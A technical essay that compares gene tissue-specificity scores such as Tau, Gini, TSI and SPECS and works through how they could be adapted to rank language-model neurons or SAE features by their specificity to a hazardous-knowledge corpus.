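
Humans and mice inherited most of their genes from a common ancestor, so a gene specific to the liver in one species should usually be specific to the liver in the other. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi compared matching genes across the 16 tissues that both data sets covered. Every score except the z-score had a correlation above 0.69 between the species. In another data set, with only six shared tissues, the correlations were above 0.75.

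This is good evidence that specificity is a stable property of genes, but it does little to distinguish between the eight scores that passed. Some of the agreement may come from genes' average expression, which correlates with all nine scores and may itself be similar in the two species. A referee of Bot and Davila-Velderrain's paper also cited published criticism of naive pairwise comparisons between species. The referee was commenting on the paper's comparison of primates, but the human-mouse test is also pairwise.

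In networks, the counterpart to comparing species is comparing scores between two training runs or two models. This is harder because biologists know which mouse gene corresponds to which human gene, but no such list exists for neurons or SAE features. Researchers first have to match the features by similarity, and many may have no match. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with just 15 features, trained five times from different random starting points. The researchers paired features between runs and counted a pair as matched if the cosine between their directions exceeded 0.7 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). On average, 93.3% of the features matched. The paper cites an earlier finding that only about 30% match in large SAEs.

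A search for hazardous knowledge would normally use a large SAE, and only about a third of its features could be matched between runs to compare their specificity scores. Those features might well be the more stable ones. An alternative that requires no matching would be to select hazard features separately in each run and compare the passages that activate them.

Each neuron keeps its place in the network throughout a training run, so saved copies of a model can be compared neuron by neuron. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance for each group of text and compared the rankings between successive copies. During pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of general text, the median rank correlation was 0.94 in one model family and 0.84 in another. The changes accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last copies was only 0.34 and 0.45. In the later stages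 of training, the median correlation between successive versions was above 0.99, although rankings changed more at the step to supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), where the correlations were 0.97 and 0.85.

These figures measure importance, not specificity. But they suggest that a list of components made early in pre-training would be out of date by the end, and that researchers should repeat the search after supervised fine-tuning.

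### Genes with known functions

The next test used the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that assigns genes to the biological processes they take part in. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi chose three processes that should be specific to particular organs and three that every tissue needs.

| Process | Where the genes should be active | Human genes |
|---|---|---|
| Making sperm | Testis | 469 |
| Neurological processes | Brain and other neural tissues | 1,338 |
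| Processing foreign chemicals | Liver and kidney | 163 |
| Protein folding | All tissues | 231 |
| Membrane organisation | All tissues | 607 |
| RNA splicing | All tissues | 383 |

All nine scores were low for most genes in the last three categories, as they should be. For the organ-specific categories, only Tau put more genes near 1 than near 0. The other scores often put the larger group near 0, among the housekeeping genes. This favours Tau, which gave high values to the genes expected to be specific but not to those expected to be active everywhere.

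But the test looks at where genes fall on the scale, and the scales differ. Take a gene with equal expression in the liver and kidney and none in the other 25 tissues, which is exactly what the third category predicts. Tau, Gini and Counts all give it 0.96. The rescaled entropy score is 0.79 and the rescaled z-score 0.69, while TSI and the squared version of SPM give it only 0.50. None of these values is a mistake, since 0.50 is a high TSI when an even response would score 0.04. (Tau has a different weakness here, which is that it can assign the gene to only one of the two organs. *Robust and rigorous identification of tissue-specific genes by statistically extending tau score* adds a statistical step to assign such genes to several tissues.)

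The AUC compares scores in a way that doesn't depend on their scale. It is the probability that a randomly chosen gene from the sperm category has a higher score than a randomly chosen gene from the splicing category. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the categories perfectly. Tau and TSI would have the same AUC. Other scores, such as Gini or SPM, could have a different AUC from Tau, but the published peaks don't show which would be higher.

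For a network, this test would need components whose function is already known. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, argue that listing these is impractical, because one neuron can serve several concepts and different sets of neurons can represent the same concept. The usual substitute is to test whether a classifier trained on the selected neurons can recognise the concept. Fan and colleagues show that this is a weak substitute, because even randomly chosen neurons do well. In the language model BERT, a classifier using 100 random neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95–98% for neurons chosen by four ranking methods.

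### Whether Tau finds more specific genes

With the common cut-off of 0.8, Tau detected almost every brain-specific or testis-specific gene that any other score detected. It also detected some that all the other scores missed except Gini, which detected many of them.

One objection is that using the same cut-off for every score favours scores that tend to be high. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi report, without showing the data, that cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 gave similar results. But the formulas guarantee this result for five of the other eight scores. The table below gives the lowest possible Tau, across 27 tissues, for a gene that passes the cut-off on another score.

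| Score the gene passes | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Entropy, rescaled | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| SPM, squared | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gini, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Counts | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

In every cell, Tau is at least as high as the cut-off, so any gene that passes on one of these scores must also pass on Tau. The simplest case is Counts, which gives a gene one point for each silent tissue and divides the total by 26. Tau gives the same points, adds part of a point for each other tissue where expression is below its maximum, and also divides by 26, so it can never be lower than Counts.

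For entropy, a rescaled score of 0.8 means at most 0.95 bits, a fifth of the maximum for 27 tissues. For a given largest share of expression, entropy is lowest when the rest is in as few tissues as possible. Two tissues with shares of 0.63 and 0.37 have an entropy of 0.95 bits, and a smaller largest share would push the entropy above that limit. The largest share must therefore be at least 0.63, so Tau is at least 0.98. For SPM, a score of 0.8 means that the squares of the other 26 values add up to at most a quarter of the largest value squared. Their average is then at most 10% of the largest value, so Tau is at least 0.90. Gini can equal Tau when all the active tissues are equally active, but it can't exceed it.

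The z-score, EE and PEM have no such guarantee, which may be why Tau found only "almost" all the genes. But lowering the common cut-off could not have changed the result for the five scores in the table, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi's better reply is that the additional genes had fitting functions. They tested the genes that only Tau identified, and those that only Tau and Gini identified, and found both sets enriched for functions of the brain or testis, as appropriate. They conclude that the other scores had missed real cases. The enrichment is convincing evidence that the additional genes are not just noise, but it is less convincing as evidence for Tau, because TSI would have found the same genes with a cut-off of 0.16. An enriched set can also contain many wrong members. Finally, every gene in these sets had its highest expression in the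 organ concerned, so some enrichment was likely whichever score was used.

The benchmark therefore shows that a cut-off of 0.8 was too strict for several of the other scores, and that Tau works well at that cut-off without adjustment. It doesn't show that Tau ranks genes better.

Later work supports using different cut-offs. In *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of microRNA Tissue Specificity and Its Association with Dysregulation*, Ismailov, Belogurov and colleagues (2026) scored microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. Tau and Gini put them in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 in normal tissues and 0.96 in cancers. The team wanted a cut-off that roughly meant "more than 90% of expression in four or fewer tissues", which came to 0.8 for Tau but 0.5 for Gini. Using 0.8 for both would have made Gini look much less sensitive, even though the rankings hardly differ. Gini also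 has no standard cut-off, since *Portrait of Tissue-Specific Coexpression Networks of Noncoding RNAs* uses 0.85.

Everaert, Volders and colleagues compared how the scores ranked genes in *SPECS*, because each score has its own scale. They took 1,000 genes with low, stable expression and raised the expression of 50 of them in one tissue. A good score should then rank those 50 near the top. When they multiplied expression by 10 or 20, they found no significant difference between the methods, which included Tau, Gini, TSI and the z-score. The methods did differ at factors between 3 and 8, where the team's own new score ranked some of the altered genes lower because the raised expression still overlapped with expression in other tissues.

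The same design would work for a language model. A researcher could raise the recorded responses of some components to one corpus and check which scores recover those components. This would test the formulas on realistic activations, but it would not show whether the components store any knowledge.

The equivalent of the overlap test for network components is to select the same number of components with each score and count how many the lists share. Fan and colleagues did something similar with six methods of ranking neurons, and found that the best-performing methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons. They treat agreement between methods as a sign that a neuron matters, which only works if the methods are independent. Among the genomic scores, Tau, TSI and Jensen-Shannon would always agree, so agreement among the three would be no more evidence than the result from one of them.

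### How closely Tau and Gini agree

*An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* (Golomb, Yoles and colleagues, 2026) calculated Tau for 18,234 human genes in two ways. One used bulk samples from 40 tissues, which mix many kinds of cell, and the other used single-cell measurements averaged within 81 cell types. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88. This is reassuring for Tau, because the two datasets divide the body differently. For a language model, a comparable test would be to regroup the same documents, for example by subject instead of by source, and check whether the components keep their ranks.

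Golomb and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.98 between Tau and Gini, so the choice between them can matter little for most genes. It could still matter for a search that keeps 100 features out of tens of thousands, because two scores can correlate closely over the whole list and still differ in their top 100. The correlation may not be as high for network components, since it depends on how their responses are distributed, which nobody seems to have checked.

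With only two corpora, however, six of the scores rank components in exactly the same order. Suppose a component's response to Wikipedia is a fraction r of its response to the hazard corpus, with r below 1. Then Tau is 1 − r, the rescaled Gini is (1 − r)/(1 + r), and TSI is 1/(1 + r). All three fall as r rises, and so do SPM, Jensen-Shannon and the rescaled entropy score. Choosing among them therefore makes no difference to the ranking until a third corpus, such as general virology, is added.

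Tau and Gini also take no account of which groups resemble each other. Golomb and colleagues give the example of two genes with a Tau of about 0.5. *ZNF101* is most active in the lymph nodes, tonsils and thymus, all parts of the immune system, while *DUSP10* is most active in unrelated tissues including the liver, pancreas, skeletal muscle and bone marrow. In a language model, a component that responds to virology, immunology and epidemiology could have the same Tau and Gini as one that responds to virology, sonnets and database code, although only the first looks like a component for biology.

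## How the strength of the response affects the score

Most specificity scores don't depend on how strong a component's responses are overall. Multiplying all the responses by ten also multiplies their maximum and total by ten, so a score that divides by either stays the same. The z-score doesn't change either, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Of the nine scores in the genomic benchmark, only Counts can change, since more groups may then pass its cut-off. The example component (8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0) would still have a Tau of 0.80 if all its responses were a thousand times weaker.

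In real data, however, weakly expressed genes tend to get higher specificity scores. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found that all nine scores fell as a gene's mean expression rose, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.93 for RNA sequencing and from −0.70 to −0.95 for microarrays. The scores also fell as maximum expression rose.

Part of this is arithmetic. Rearranging the formula for Tau gives

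mean = M × (1 − Tau × (n − 1)/n)

With 27 tissues, a gene's mean expression is 81% of its maximum if its Tau is 0.2, but only 13% if its Tau is 0.9. Two genes with the same peak can therefore differ sixfold in their means only because one is more specific. This doesn't explain the correlation with maximum expression. Part of that correlation is probably biological, since many housekeeping genes make products that every cell needs in bulk. The rest comes from how researchers measure and process the data, and these effects would also occur in a language model.

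### Logarithms and units

Biologists usually take logarithms of expression values before calculating a score. Values below 1 have negative logarithms, so biologists often add 1 first. Suppose a component has a response of 100 to one corpus and 10 to each of five others. Its raw Tau is 0.90. Applying log₂(1 + x) changes the responses to 6.66 and 3.46 and lowers Tau to 0.48.

The transformation also makes Tau depend on the level of the response. In every row below, the top response is ten times the others:

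| Top response | Each of the other five | Tau, raw | Tau after log₂(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Rows with weak responses look more specific after the log₂(1 + x) transform. For small values, the transform is nearly proportional to x, so a tenfold ratio between two values stays close to tenfold, but for large values adding 1 hardly matters and the logarithm shrinks the ratio. This effect alone would produce a negative correlation between Tau and expression level.

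The choice of unit matters for the same reason. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 10% of tokens in the hazard corpus and 1% in each of the others. After the transformation, its Tau is 0.90 if the researcher records frequencies as fractions, 0.71 as percentages and 0.20 as counts per million tokens. Genomics has standard units but activations don't, so a Tau calculated on logarithms means little unless the researcher reports the unit.

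Setting negative logarithms to zero, instead of adding 1, can have a larger effect. *Atlas of tissue-specific and tissue-preferential gene expression*, a study of Scots pine, does this. A gene with an expression of 2 in one tissue and 1 in all the others has a raw Tau of 0.50, but it gets a Tau of 1 under this rule because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The study excludes genes detected in only one of its 30 samples, but that filter wouldn't remove this gene.

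Taking logarithms still makes sense for gene expression. When Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi left them out, scores generally agreed less well between sets of tissues and between species, and Tau sometimes failed to identify broadly expressed genes at all. For neurons or SAE features, it would be sensible to rank components with and without logarithms and see how many of the top candidates change.

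### Cut-offs and missed detections

A cut-off on the response can produce a high specificity score even when the responses are similar. Suppose a gene's expression is 1.1 in one tissue and 0.9 in each of five others. Its Tau is 0.18, but if the researcher treats every value below 1 as zero, Tau rises to 1. The benchmark used this cut-off. It doesn't affect strongly expressed genes, because all their values are far above 1.

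Random sampling has a similar effect. Sequencing reads only some of the RNA in a sample, so it can miss a weakly expressed gene in several tissues by chance. Ekblom, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated the size of this bias in *Digital gene expression analysis of the zebra finch genome*. Across six tissues, the correlation between Tau and total expression was −0.29. In 452 simulated data sets, resampled in a way meant to remove any real link between the two, the correlation still averaged −0.12. Sampling therefore explains only part of the relationship.

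To guard against this, they discarded any Tau based on three or fewer reads (sequenced fragments) and assigned a floor of 2 copies per million to every tissue where the gene was not detected. The immune gene *CD1A* had about 16 reads from the spleen, one from the liver and none from the other four tissues. Its raw Tau would be 0.99 without the floor and 0.96 with it. Applying both the floor and a logarithm gives the published value of 0.82.

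With this method, weakly expressed genes can no longer reach the top of the scale. A gene with four reads, all from the spleen, scores about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for a gene with 400. The lower score is reasonable because four reads are poor evidence that a gene is not expressed in other tissues.

In *Robust and rigorous identification of tissue-specific genes by statistically extending tau score*, Lüleci and Yılmaz use filters instead of a floor. Their method, extended Tau, first removes "null" genes, which never exceed 1 unit of expression in any tissue. It calculates Tau from the logarithms of the rest, but ignores the result for "weak" genes, which stay below 10 in every tissue. The remaining genes count as specific if their Tau is at least 0.85. In data from GTEx, a project that measured expression in 53 human tissues, the 19,676 genes divided as follows:

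| Category | Genes |
|---|---|
| Null | 2,672 |
| Weak | 2,788 |
| Widespread | 11,434 |
| Specific | 2,782 |

The paper also states that specific genes must exceed 10 in all tissues, which is probably a mistake. A gene with an expression level of 10 in every other tissue would need over four million units in its top tissue to reach a Tau of 0.85 on log-transformed values, but these units are counted per million.

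The second part of extended Tau assigns a gene to several tissues. Besides its top tissue, a specific gene belongs to any tissue where its expression is above

M − z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the gene's non-zero values and z is a constant fitted to each data set. In GTEx, this raised the number of gene-tissue pairs from 2,782 to 4,680, or about 1.7 tissues per gene. For example, ordinary Tau assigns the gene *ALPI* to the small intestine alone, while extended Tau adds the duodenum, which is the first part of the small intestine. In a language model, the same step could flag components that belong to both the hazard corpus and general virology.

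The filters don't make the results fully reproducible. Lüleci and Yılmaz applied the method to five data sets and found between 2,063 and 2,983 specific genes in each, but only 484 were specific in all five. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the data sets cover different tissues, with between 13 and 56 in each.

The cut-off of 0.85 is also only a convention. *Gene expression and pollen performance indicate altered postmating selection between Solanum species* uses 0.7 for three plant tissues, and *Characterisation and functional predictions of canine long non-coding RNAs* uses 0.95. Taking the logarithm can by itself move a component's score from 0.90 to 0.48, so none of these cut-offs should be carried over to a network.

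### Using every cut-off at once

Bot and Davila-Velderrain use many response cut-offs instead of choosing one. They divide the range of expression values into 50 levels and, for each level, calculate a gene's breadth, which is the fraction of tissues where its expression exceeds that level. Plotting breadth against level gives a falling curve. A housekeeping gene's curve stays high and then drops suddenly, while the curve of a gene active in one tissue drops early and then stays low.

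Three numbers summarize each curve. The area under the curve measures the overall level and breadth of expression, the rate of decline (dRate) measures how uniform the expression is, and lbSpec measures specificity on a scale from 0 to 1. lbSpec is an average along the curve that gives more weight to expression levels that few tissues reach.

For the example component, five of the six groups are above 0, three are above 1, two are above 2 and one is above 4. The area under its curve is 5/6 + 3/6 + 2 × 2/6 + 4 × 1/6 = 2.67, which is also its mean response. With fine enough levels, the area always equals the mean. Averaging 1 minus the breadth, from zero up to the gene's maximum M, therefore gives 1 − mean/M, which is Tau multiplied by (n − 1)/n. If lbSpec is this average, as its description suggests, then using every cut-off gives almost the same score as Tau. Bot and Davila-Velderrain report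 that lbSpec closely matches Tau, and they take this as evidence that lbSpec is robust. The curves still show the level and breadth of a response separately, but lbSpec probably adds little to a ranking.

When Bot and Davila-Velderrain removed up to half of the 50 tissues at random, correlations with the original scores stayed above 0.96. Scores from different random removals of the same size also correlated with one another, at above 0.99 for the area, above 0.96 for lbSpec and at least 0.84 for dRate. But removing half still leaves 25 tissues, so this is a much easier test than the benchmark's sets of five.

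The two reviewers liked the idea, but both asked how much the results depend on the number of levels. One wrote that the paper lacked a proper evaluation of noisy data, small samples and shallow sequencing, and the other wanted a comparison with existing scores, at least Tau and Gini. Bot and Davila-Velderrain warn that in noisy data, genes detected weakly in a few samples will look highly specific. Even in their good data, lbSpec was unusually high among the genes that the Human Protein Atlas lists as not detected in any tissue. Weak responses are therefore still a problem without the single cut-off.

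### Frequency, magnitude and sign

The strength of a component's response can mean how often it activates or how strongly. Suppose an SAE feature fires on 10% of hazard tokens with an activation of 1, and on 1% of virology tokens with an activation of 10. It fires ten times as often on hazard tokens, but its mean activation over all tokens is the same in both corpora. Frequency is less sensitive to a few extreme values, but it counts the weakest activation the same as the strongest.

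Frequencies can be compared by ratio or by difference. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of slang, ranks 131,072 SAE features by how often they fire on slang uses of a term minus how often they fire on literal uses. Unlike Tau, a difference depends on how large the frequencies are. A feature that fires on 0.1% of hazard tokens can't score more than 0.1 percentage points, even if it never fires on anything else. This keeps rare features with accidental patterns from ranking high, but it does the same to rare features that are truly specific. Ranked by difference against Wikipedia, the general virology component from the opening example (12% and 1%) would rank above the hazard-specific one (6% and 0%).

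Frequency has another problem when neuron values can be negative, because some methods count a neuron as active whenever its value is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on two models at two points in the neuron's computation. At the first point, the share of positive values varied between layers from 0.16 to 0.48. At the second, it was within 0.002 of one half in every layer, so the sign carried almost no information. Sign-based methods lost 74–94% of their selectivity when they used the second point instead of the first, while the paper's own method, which uses the distribution of the values, lost 29–50%. A researcher should therefore check how often neurons are positive before using the sign to count activations.

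Another option is to compare ranks. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by a neuron's raw value and uses average precision to measure how close to the top the sentences about a given concept are. Only the order matters, so the score can handle negative values and doesn't change with the units or after taking a logarithm. The method works less well for a rare SAE feature, which is exactly zero on most sentences and so leaves them tied.

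### Features that fire only a few times

Rare features cause the most serious version of the weak-gene problem. Suppose a feature fires three times across six corpora of equal size and has no real preference. Each firing has a one in six chance of being in the hazard corpus, so the chance that all three are there is 1/216. Among 2,000 such features, about nine will have a Tau of 1 with the hazard corpus as their top group. They will rank above a feature that fires 500 times on hazardous text and once on virology.

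The simplest remedy is a minimum count. If every feature in the SAE fires the same number of times and has no preference, the expected number of false "perfect" features is:

| Firings per feature | Among 2,000 features | Among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4,630 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 129 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

The minimum therefore needs to rise with the size of the SAE. The calculation also assumes that firings are independent, but a feature that fires once in a document will often fire again in it. If all three firings usually came from one document, the chance would be close to one in six, and about 330 of the 2,000 features would look perfect, so it is safer to count documents than tokens.

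Published minimums vary widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires a feature to fire on about one in 1,000 tokens. *A Universal Vibe?* applies no minimum to its ranking, but when it tests features as classifiers, it requires at least ten firings and activity on at least 5% of slang tokens. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) first drops neurons whose activity is weak in every language.

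A strict minimum can exclude many of an SAE's features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) kept only features that had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of those examples. Together, these rules excluded an average of 35% of features in smaller SAEs and 79% in SAEs with a million features. Tian et al. acknowledge that this biases their results towards common features and may miss important rare ones. Knowledge of one dangerous technique could easily be in a rare feature. Collecting more hazardous text would help such a feature reach a minimum count, but not a minimum percentage.

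Rare features can be unreliable detectors for other reasons too. Tian and colleagues generated new texts similar to each feature's examples and measured how often the feature fired on them. The average rate was 92–94% in SAEs with about 65,000 features but only 85–87% in those with a million. Missed firings make small counts smaller, as shallow sequencing does for genes, and could create false specificity if they were more common in one corpus than another.

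A gentler alternative to a minimum is to add a small number, called a pseudocount, to every count so that a zero doesn't produce an infinite ratio. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count before comparing the odds that a feature fires in two sets of protein sequences. Suppose one feature fires in 3 of 1,000 hazard documents and another in 60, and neither fires in any of 1,000 harmless ones. Both log odds ratios would be infinite without the pseudocount, but adding 0.5 makes them 1.9 and 4.9 (using natural logarithms).

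The rarer feature still looks fairly specific at 1.9, so the score also needs to account for uncertainty. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), which compares words rather than features, divides the log odds ratio by its standard deviation. By the usual formula, this gives about 1.3 for the rarer feature and 3.4 for the more common one, so only the more common one stands out from chance. The protein study instead adds a significance test and requires a feature to fire in at least 5% of the sequences of interest, a minimum the rarer feature would not meet.

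Significance tests on thousands of features need a correction because some features will pass by chance. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies the strict Holm-Bonferroni correction to 24,576 SAE features because a person then has to interpret each feature that passes. At the usual 5% level, the best feature would need a p-value below about 1 in 490,000. In the six-corpus example, a feature needs at least eight firings to reach that level, even if all of them are on hazardous text, so the correction also implies a minimum firing count.

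A looser approach limits the expected share of false discoveries. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gave each feature a "knockoff" that imitates its correlations with other features but has no link to the label, then kept the features that predicted the label clearly better than their knockoffs. With a 10% limit on the expected false share, 129 of 512 features passed as predictors of sentiment in film reviews. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious. This goes too far, because a useful feature can also fail when another feature duplicates it or when the test has too little data. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and a search for rare hazard features couldn't start with that filter.

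Any feature that passes should then be tested on text that wasn't used to select it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features on one set of Wikipedia articles and validates them on another, with no article in both. If the nine false features from the example each fired three more times on new text, we would expect 0.04 of them to fire only on the hazard corpus again. Features that don't fire on the new text remain unconfirmed, which is another reason to collect a lot of new text.

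Testing on new documents from the same corpora can't reveal that a feature responds to their style or layout. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* scores each word on two benchmarks and ranks it by the lower score. The equivalent for hazardous knowledge would be to score each feature on two hazard corpora from different kinds of source, such as research papers and textbooks, and use the lower score.

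Rarity can still distort later experiments, even when the specificity is real. Ablating a set of rare features may do little damage to a model because they seldom fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) handles a similar problem by pairing each feature of interest with another from the same SAE that fires about equally often. Pairing within ten percentile points reduced the difference in firing frequency between the two groups from 0.72 standard deviations to 0.08, and about 70% of the features of interest could be paired. An ablation test could likewise compare hazard-specific features with unspecific ones that fire about as often.

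## Unequal samples and closely related groups

Unequal samples and closely related groups can both distort a specificity score. One group may have hundreds of samples and another only a handful, and the samples within a group may differ widely. Several groups may also be near-copies of one another, such as 13 regions of the same brain. Genomics has corrections for both problems. The correction for unequal samples suits a search for hazardous knowledge, but the correction for related groups can hide the components that such a search most needs to reject.

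### Comparing samples instead of averages

Most specificity scores start from one average per group. The Human Protein Atlas's *HPA RNA-seq data overview* lists 818 GTEx samples of skeletal muscle but only 11 of kidney medulla, the inner part of the kidney. If samples vary equally in both tissues, the kidney average has a standard error about 8.6 times as large. Tau does not account for this difference. For language models, the hazard corpus is likely to be the smaller group, because dangerous text is scarcer than Wikipedia text.

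Pooling all the other documents doesn't help, because the largest corpus then dominates. Suppose a component is equally active on hazardous text and general virology, and always less active on Wikipedia. If the comparison pool holds 10,000 Wikipedia articles and 100 virology papers, the component will be more active on a random hazardous document than on a random document from the pool 99.5% of the time. It looks almost perfectly specific only because virology makes up 1% of the pool. Bioconductor's *Marker gene detection*, a guide to finding genes that distinguish cell types, avoids pooling for this reason and compares each pair of groups separately.

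SPECS, the score that Everaert and colleagues developed, also works in pairs. For the group of interest d and another group k, it takes every possible pair of one sample from each and finds the share in which the sample from d is higher. This share is the AUC for the two groups. SPECS is then a weighted sum over all the other groups:

SPECS(d) = Σ πₖ × P(sample from k < sample from d)

The weights π sum to 1. They can be equal or match each group's share of the population of interest.

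Suppose a component's responses are 9, 5 and 3 on three hazard documents, 4 and 2 on two virology documents, and 1 and 0 on two code documents. The hazard response is higher in five of the six pairs with virology (the exception is 3 against 4) and in all six pairs with code. If virology and code have equal weight, SPECS is the average of 0.83 and 1, or 0.92. Adding a thousand similar code documents wouldn't change the score, because code would still have half the weight.

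A score of 1 means every sample from the group has a higher value than every sample from elsewhere, and 0 means every one has a lower value. Everaert and colleagues call a gene specific to a tissue if it scores above 0.95 there, and specifically absent if it scores below 0.05. They calculated SPECS for 56,202 genes in 12,766 GTEx samples from 31 tissues, with between 7 and 1,854 samples per tissue. Most scores were around 0.5. Thirty of the tissues had specific genes, from two in the oesophagus to 7,948 in the testis, and 17 had specifically absent ones. The specific genes included well-known markers, such as the prostate marker *KLK3*, which encodes the PSA measured in cancer screening.

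SPECS needs care with SAE features because the printed formula counts a tie as a loss, while the usual AUC counts it as half a win. Component C from the opening example is active on 6% of hazard tokens and on nothing else. When tokens are compared individually, nearly every comparison is a tie at zero, so C's SPECS is only 0.06, which almost makes it "specifically absent" from the hazard corpus. Counting ties as half a win raises this to 0.53. Comparing whole documents by the number of times the feature fires in each would be better. A long hazard document will almost always contain at least one firing, so C's score would then be close to 1.

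### What the SPECS tests show

Everaert and colleagues also ran a version of the earlier test in which they added a constant to genes' expression in every sample from one tissue, instead of multiplying the expression. The data came from ten GTEx tissues with 11 to 490 samples each. SPECS found the altered genes clearly better than the other scores when the constant was small, but the differences disappeared when it was above 50 counts.

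The formulas suggest why. SPECS depends on how cleanly a tissue's samples separate from the others, however small the difference in size. Suppose a gene has an average count of 8 in every tissue, and adding 10 to every sample from one tissue raises that tissue's average to 18. The gene's Tau is only 0.56, which a very weakly expressed gene could reach by chance. But if the gene's original counts all differ by less than 10, every altered sample is higher than every unaltered one, so SPECS is 1.

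Another test added 100 counts and then increased the variance up to 50-fold. Only the SPECS score fell. The other scores use only averages, so the growing overlap between tissues didn't affect them. This overlap matters for monitoring, where an alarm has to classify one document at a time. A component with a high average on hazardous text is a poor detector if the average comes from a few extreme documents.

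The evidence that SPECS tolerates small groups is weaker. Everaert and colleagues kept between 20% and 100% of the samples from the altered tissue and found no significant change in the scores (p = 0.874). However, they had added 100 counts to genes that averaged below 10, a difference so large that almost any subset of the samples would give a score near 1.

Small groups are a problem mainly because unspecific components can score highly by luck. Suppose a component has no preference and the other corpora are large. Each hazard document then has a random position among the other documents, and SPECS is the average of those positions. The table gives the number of components expected to pass 0.95 by chance, out of a million:

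| Hazard documents | False passes per million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 560 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.1 |

Seven documents seem to be enough, but only if they are independent. Seven papers from one laboratory may share a style unrelated to the hazard, in which case they provide less evidence than seven independent papers.

Everaert and colleagues offer an empirical Bayes correction for scores that are high by chance. It uses all the genes together to estimate how much of a high score is likely to be chance, and reduces the score accordingly. The correction is optional because it is slow on large tables, and they used the fixed cut-offs for GTEx instead.

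An ordinary z-score includes the unusual tissues in its mean and standard deviation, which makes those tissues look less unusual. AdaTiSS, a tissue-specificity score from 2021, reduces this effect by giving outlying values little weight when it estimates the mean and standard deviation of a gene's typical expression. A tissue's score is its distance from that mean, measured in those standard deviations. *Integrative cross‐tissue analysis unveils complement‐immunoglobulin augmentation and dysbiosis‐related fatty acid metabolic remodeling*, a study of ageing in mammals, uses AdaTiSS to find tissue-specific proteins, which must score at least 4 in one tissue and at least 1.5 more there than in any other.

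The second condition is more useful for hazardous knowledge. A component that responds equally to the hazard corpus and virology would fail it, whatever its score. The example component from the earlier sections (8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0) would probably pass. As a rough guide, when the mean and standard deviation exclude the hazard corpus, the component's z-score is 4.2 for the hazard corpus and 1.6 for virology.

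### Thirteen regions of one brain

GTEx divides the body into 54 tissues, and 13 of them are parts of the brain. A gene that is equally active in all 13 and silent everywhere else is as specific to the brain as a gene can be, but its z-score is only 1.76, below a cut-off of 2. If GTEx had sampled only one brain region, the z-score would be 6.33.

Bondhus, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing the transcriptome*, correct for this by giving less weight to tissues that resemble others. Their procedure has four steps:

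1. Compare the tissues' expression profiles, using the cosine between each pair as the similarity.
2. Build a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar tissues or clusters. The length of each branch reflects dissimilarity.
3. Share out weights along the tree.
4. Calculate the specificity score with those weights.

The third step uses a rule from ClustalW, a program that aligns genetic sequences. Each point on the tree gets the weight

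w = d/m + w(parent)

where d is the length of the branch leading to the point and m is the number of tissues beyond it. The root has a weight of 0. Tissues thus divide the weight of any branch they share and keep the whole weight of any branch of their own.

The same rule would work for corpora. Suppose a table has ten corpora, and the hazard corpus and four virology corpora form one cluster. The branch from the root to the cluster has length 0.45, and each of the five corpora then has its own branch of length 0.05. The other five corpora are unrelated, and each joins the root directly on a branch of length 0.50. The cluster's branch contributes 0.45/5 = 0.09 to each of its members, so each virology corpus has a weight of 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. Each unrelated corpus has a weight of 0.50, about three and a half times as much.

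Weighted Tau is a weighted average of how far each of the other groups falls below the strongest:

weighted Tau = Σ w(1 − x/M) / (Σw − weight of the strongest group)

The strongest group's weight doesn't affect the result, because the group adds nothing to the numerator of this fraction and the formula subtracts its weight from the denominator.

Bondhus and colleagues first measured how much the problem matters. They scored every gene on all 54 tissues, and again on a balanced set with only one brain region, repeating this for each of the 13 regions. The average correlations between the two sets of scores were high even without weights:

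| Score | Balanced against unbalanced |
|---|---|
| Gini | 0.991 |
| Tau | 0.989 |
| z-score | 0.962 |
| TSI | 0.939 |

Weighting raised all four correlations, but Tau and Gini had little room to improve. An overall correlation is also a poor measure of this problem, because most genes have nothing to do with the brain. Brain functions were heavily over-represented among the 1% of genes whose scores fell most when the extra regions were added.

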